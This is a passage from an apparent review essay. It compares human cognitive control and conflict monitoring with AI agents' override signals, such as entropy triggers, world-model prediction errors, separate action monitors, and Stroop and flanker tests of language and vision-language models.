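| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Reasoning before the answer | 0.65 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | Answer | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | Reasoning before the answer | 0.76 |

The web agents often had high entropy on correct steps because they could reasonably continue in several ways. Botvinick and colleagues' word-reading model had the same problem with FI, where several acceptable completions competed.

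The Qwen model had the opposite problem. It wrote out its reasoning first, and its answer was already determined by the time it gave it, so the entropy of the answer did not help detect errors. Similarly, in Dehaene and colleagues' experiment, people's errors produced no ERN after a two-second wait. Measuring entropy during the reasoning worked better. The GLM model also reasoned first, but the entropy of its answers remained useful, so written reasoning doesn't always remove the signal.

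An AUC doesn't show how many false alarms a particular threshold would produce. *INSIGHT* (2025) gives figures for models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. In one of its tests, an entropy trigger caught about 82 percent of the cases that needed help, but only 32 percent of its alarms were justified. At those rates, for every 100 cases that needed help, the trigger would miss about 18 and raise about 170 false alarms. A person who gets that many false alarms might soon stop responding.

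A trigger can avoid misses by asking for help constantly, so it should be compared with a baseline. *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that can hand control to an expert, includes a method that asks at random and a detector that compares the current input with the training data. The detector is closer to a novelty rule than to conflict monitoring, since it can respond to an unfamiliar scene even when the policy is confident. It would still miss the closed door, because the route to it looks the same as always.

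### Does more thinking pay?

More thinking won't necessarily improve an uncertain answer. A model that lacks the relevant fact could reason at length and still have to guess.

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes experiments in which models reconsider their answers. It classifies prompts as uncertain if their entropy on the first attempt is in the top fifth. It also tests whether entropy predicts a correct second answer after controlling for whether the first was correct. In at least one analysis of larger models, the association was small and not statistically significant.

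Other work lets the agent choose its own mode. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) steers changes in entropy to guide a model's choice between reasoning first and answering directly, while *When to Plan* (2026) treats the choice between reacting and planning as something to learn. Both address the decision that Shenhav and colleagues described, but switching modes doesn't show that an agent estimates the value of switching.

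A direct test of expected value as an override signal would require an agent to predict, for each problem, how much it would benefit from extra computation and how many resources that computation would use. Researchers could then run the extra computation every time and compare the predictions with the results. The results above don't provide this test because an entropy threshold doesn't predict either quantity.

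### When predictions fail

Researchers have tested surprise more directly in agents that learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next. They monitor the model's prediction errors while the agent works. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) reports that this method detected most of the changes made to the environment, though some could not be distinguished from noise.

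The paper also warns that a prediction error doesn't show whether a change matters. A car can correct an error in its forward position fairly easily, but it can't directly control sideways movement, so an equally large sideways error may be much more dangerous. The paper suggests giving some errors more weight, or training the agent to respond to them.

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) uses a threshold on prediction error to detect changes. It assumes that where the world model predicts badly, the policy is also unreliable, because both learned from the same data. This is a sensible starting point, but it can fail in two ways. If someone repaints the front door, the robot will wrongly predict what it will see, even though going to that door is still right. In Norman's drive, the predictions were accurate but the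 destination was wrong.

Detectors can also miss slow changes. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) studied gradual drift in the information an agent receives, as when a sensor wears out. Whether a detector caught the drift depended on the world model's usual level of error, the detector's sensitivity and how the environment behaved. When the disturbance was periodic, the prediction error contained no information about the drift, so a more sensitive detector wouldn't have helped.

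Random failures create the opposite risk, of reacting to a change that hasn't happened. One trigger in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) requires the prediction to fail on more than two consecutive visits to the same situation. The researchers tried several thresholds and chose two to balance false alarms against missed changes. With this trigger alone, the delivery robot would have to find the door closed three times in a row before it adapted.

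An agent can also use prediction errors to decide between habit and planning. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) describes a navigation agent that judges the two by the same kinds of error as in theories of how people arbitrate between them. If the agent's map has no prediction for an action, planning receives an error of 1, so a gap in the map makes the agent trust planning less.

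### Checking an action before taking it

A separate check can catch a wrong action even when the system that proposed it was confident. In *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) built a planner from several copies of a language model, each with a different job. One copy proposed actions, and another, the Monitor, checked them against the rules of the task. If an action broke a rule, the Monitor rejected it and explained why, and the first copy proposed another.

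The researchers tested the planner on a written version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs according to set rules. Without the Monitor, 31 percent of moves in the three-disk version were invalid. When the researchers removed other parts of the planner instead, no moves were invalid. The figures don't show how often the Monitor rejected legal moves. The planner also ran on GPT-4, which is now an old model.

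Mondal and colleagues compare the Monitor to the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), citing the ACC's role in conflict monitoring. But the Monitor checks a proposed action against a rule rather than measuring competition between actions, so it can reject a move even when no other move competes with it. The result therefore supports using a separate check on proposed actions, but not the idea that conflict is the override signal.

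The second source can be the same model, asked a separate question. Mondal and colleagues note that language models often try to move between rooms that aren't connected, although they can identify the same moves as invalid when asked separately. Such a question can prompt the model to use a fact it already has, and might have reminded the professor that his usual door was closed. But a separate question can't supply a fact that the model doesn't have, and two copies of one model will often have the same mistaken information.

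*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) applies monitoring to cases where a less important instruction contradicts a more important one. One monitor examines the instructions, and another reviews a draft response. The paper measures how often each monitor detects a real conflict and how often it gives a warning when the instructions agree. Researchers need both measures to judge any override signal, because a monitor that always gave a warning would score perfectly on the first.

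Fixed rules are the simplest counterpart to Norman and Shallice's list. An engineer could require a program to get permission before deleting files, however confident its policy is. Such a rule works without detecting uncertainty, but only for the actions it covers. The Tower of Hanoi result is about illegal moves in a puzzle, so it doesn't directly test rules for dangerous actions.

### Stroop and flanker tests of AI models

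Researchers have also given AI models the tasks that psychologists use to study control in people. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of 54 open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, with published human results. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 models on image-based tasks, including Stroop and flanker tasks and more realistic versions, such as a photograph with a misleading label.

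| Test | Accuracy, congruent | Accuracy, incongruent |
|---|---|---|
| People, Stroop | 97.6% | 92.5% |
| Hou and colleagues' models, Stroop in text | 92.6% | 55.5% |
| Wang and colleagues' models, standard conflict tasks | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Wang and colleagues' models, tasks with an added conflict | 63.4% | 29.7% |

Hou and colleagues' models gave the distracting word as their answer on 37.6 percent of incongruent trials, compared with 4.2 percent for people. The models differed less from people on other tasks. In the go/no-go task, they responded on 25.4 percent of no-go trials, compared with 21.4 percent for people, a difference that could be due to chance.

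Results on the flanker task vary between studies. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) reports near-perfect accuracy on congruent strings of letters but only 40 to 60 percent on incongruent ones. With two possible responses, guessing would give 50 percent. In Hou and colleagues' version, which used arrows, conflict raised the error rate by an average of 12.5 points for models and 5.9 for people, but the difference between the two groups wasn't reliable.

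These results don't establish that the models have a strong reading habit and weak control. Hou and colleagues presented the ink colour as a written label, so their models had to read to name it. In Wang and colleagues' Stroop images, 37 of 43 models were about equally accurate at identifying the colour and the text, so most showed no difference in accuracy comparable to the asymmetry that pointed to habit in Stroop's original results. Some of these models' errors may come from misunderstanding the task.

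Larger models generally performed better on the standard conflicts. On the harder tasks, small models scored near chance, while large ones scored well on congruent trials but below chance on incongruent ones. Wang and colleagues compare this with people responding after different amounts of preparation, as in Hardwick and colleagues' experiment. The curves look alike, but the analogy is loose because a person's preparation changes within one trial, while a model's size is fixed.

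Wang and colleagues conclude that control can emerge without a specialised control module. Their accuracy scores show that some models resolve conflict, but not whether anything inside those models detects it.

Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, came closer to testing this by having 13 models name the ink colours of two words in each image. When the second word was incongruent, twelve models gave the right colour a higher probability if the first word was also incongruent, which resembles the congruency sequence effect. The two words never shared a colour or a meaning, so simple repetition can't explain the result. The one model that didn't show the effect was large and made no errors in any condition.

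Hu then looked inside one of the models and found a group of features (patterns of internal activity) that were more active when both words were incongruent. Switching these features off caused far more errors on incongruent second words but had little effect on congruent ones.

| First word | Errors on an incongruent second word, before | After switching the features off |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 17.5% | 59.2% |
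| Incongruent | 2.5% | 20.8% |

Such an intervention is very hard to carry out on the human ACC. Here it shows that the features help the model do the task, but not that they detect conflict. According to the 2001 theory, a conflict detector should be less active on the second of two incongruent trials, as the ACC was in the imaging studies. These features were more active, which would fit a part that supplies control. But both words were in the same image, so the higher activity might reflect two conflicts instead of one.

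Hu also raises the possibility that an incongruent first word makes the instructions clearer, because with a congruent one, reading the word and naming its ink colour give the same answer. The features Hu switched off were active in many unrelated contexts, and without them the model sometimes answered "ink" instead of a colour, so switching them off may have disrupted more than the handling of conflict.

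### A familiar name isn't a mechanism

Some comparisons between AI and human control rest only on similar design or vocabulary. *Automatic Minds* (2025) argues that language models carry out contention scheduling with no supervisory system, and that the user's prompt temporarily serves as one. It equates contention scheduling with the models' attention mechanism, which calculates how much each part of the input influences the output. Both involve competition, but attention blends the competing inputs, whereas contention scheduling selects one action. The comparison may suggest useful experiments, but it isn't evidence that the two mechanisms are the same.

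*PsychoAgent* (2026) describes a controller that combines an agent's simulated mood, memories and standards of behaviour before the agent acts. The paper presents the controller as inspired only by the ACC's function, not as a simulation of the brain.

A module can also have a psychological name without affecting what the agent does. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Computation or Merely Naming?*, examined one agent system with 25 modules named after mental processes. Eighteen of them computed values that never reached the system's output. One calculated a real entropy value that had no effect on the output, another chose its level of "uncertainty" at random, and the code that called the "dopamine" module discarded its reward value.

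AI agents did the initial inspection. Chen and colleagues ran experiments on 11 of the modules but didn't separately measure how reliable the agents were. They also studied only one system, so their results don't show how common the problem is. But their method can be used to test any supposed override signal, because it traces whether the signal's value affects what the agent does next. Chen and colleagues also repaired the system's planner, and its success rate rose from 2.8 to 100 percent, so the planner had failed because of faulty code and not because the idea was unworkable.
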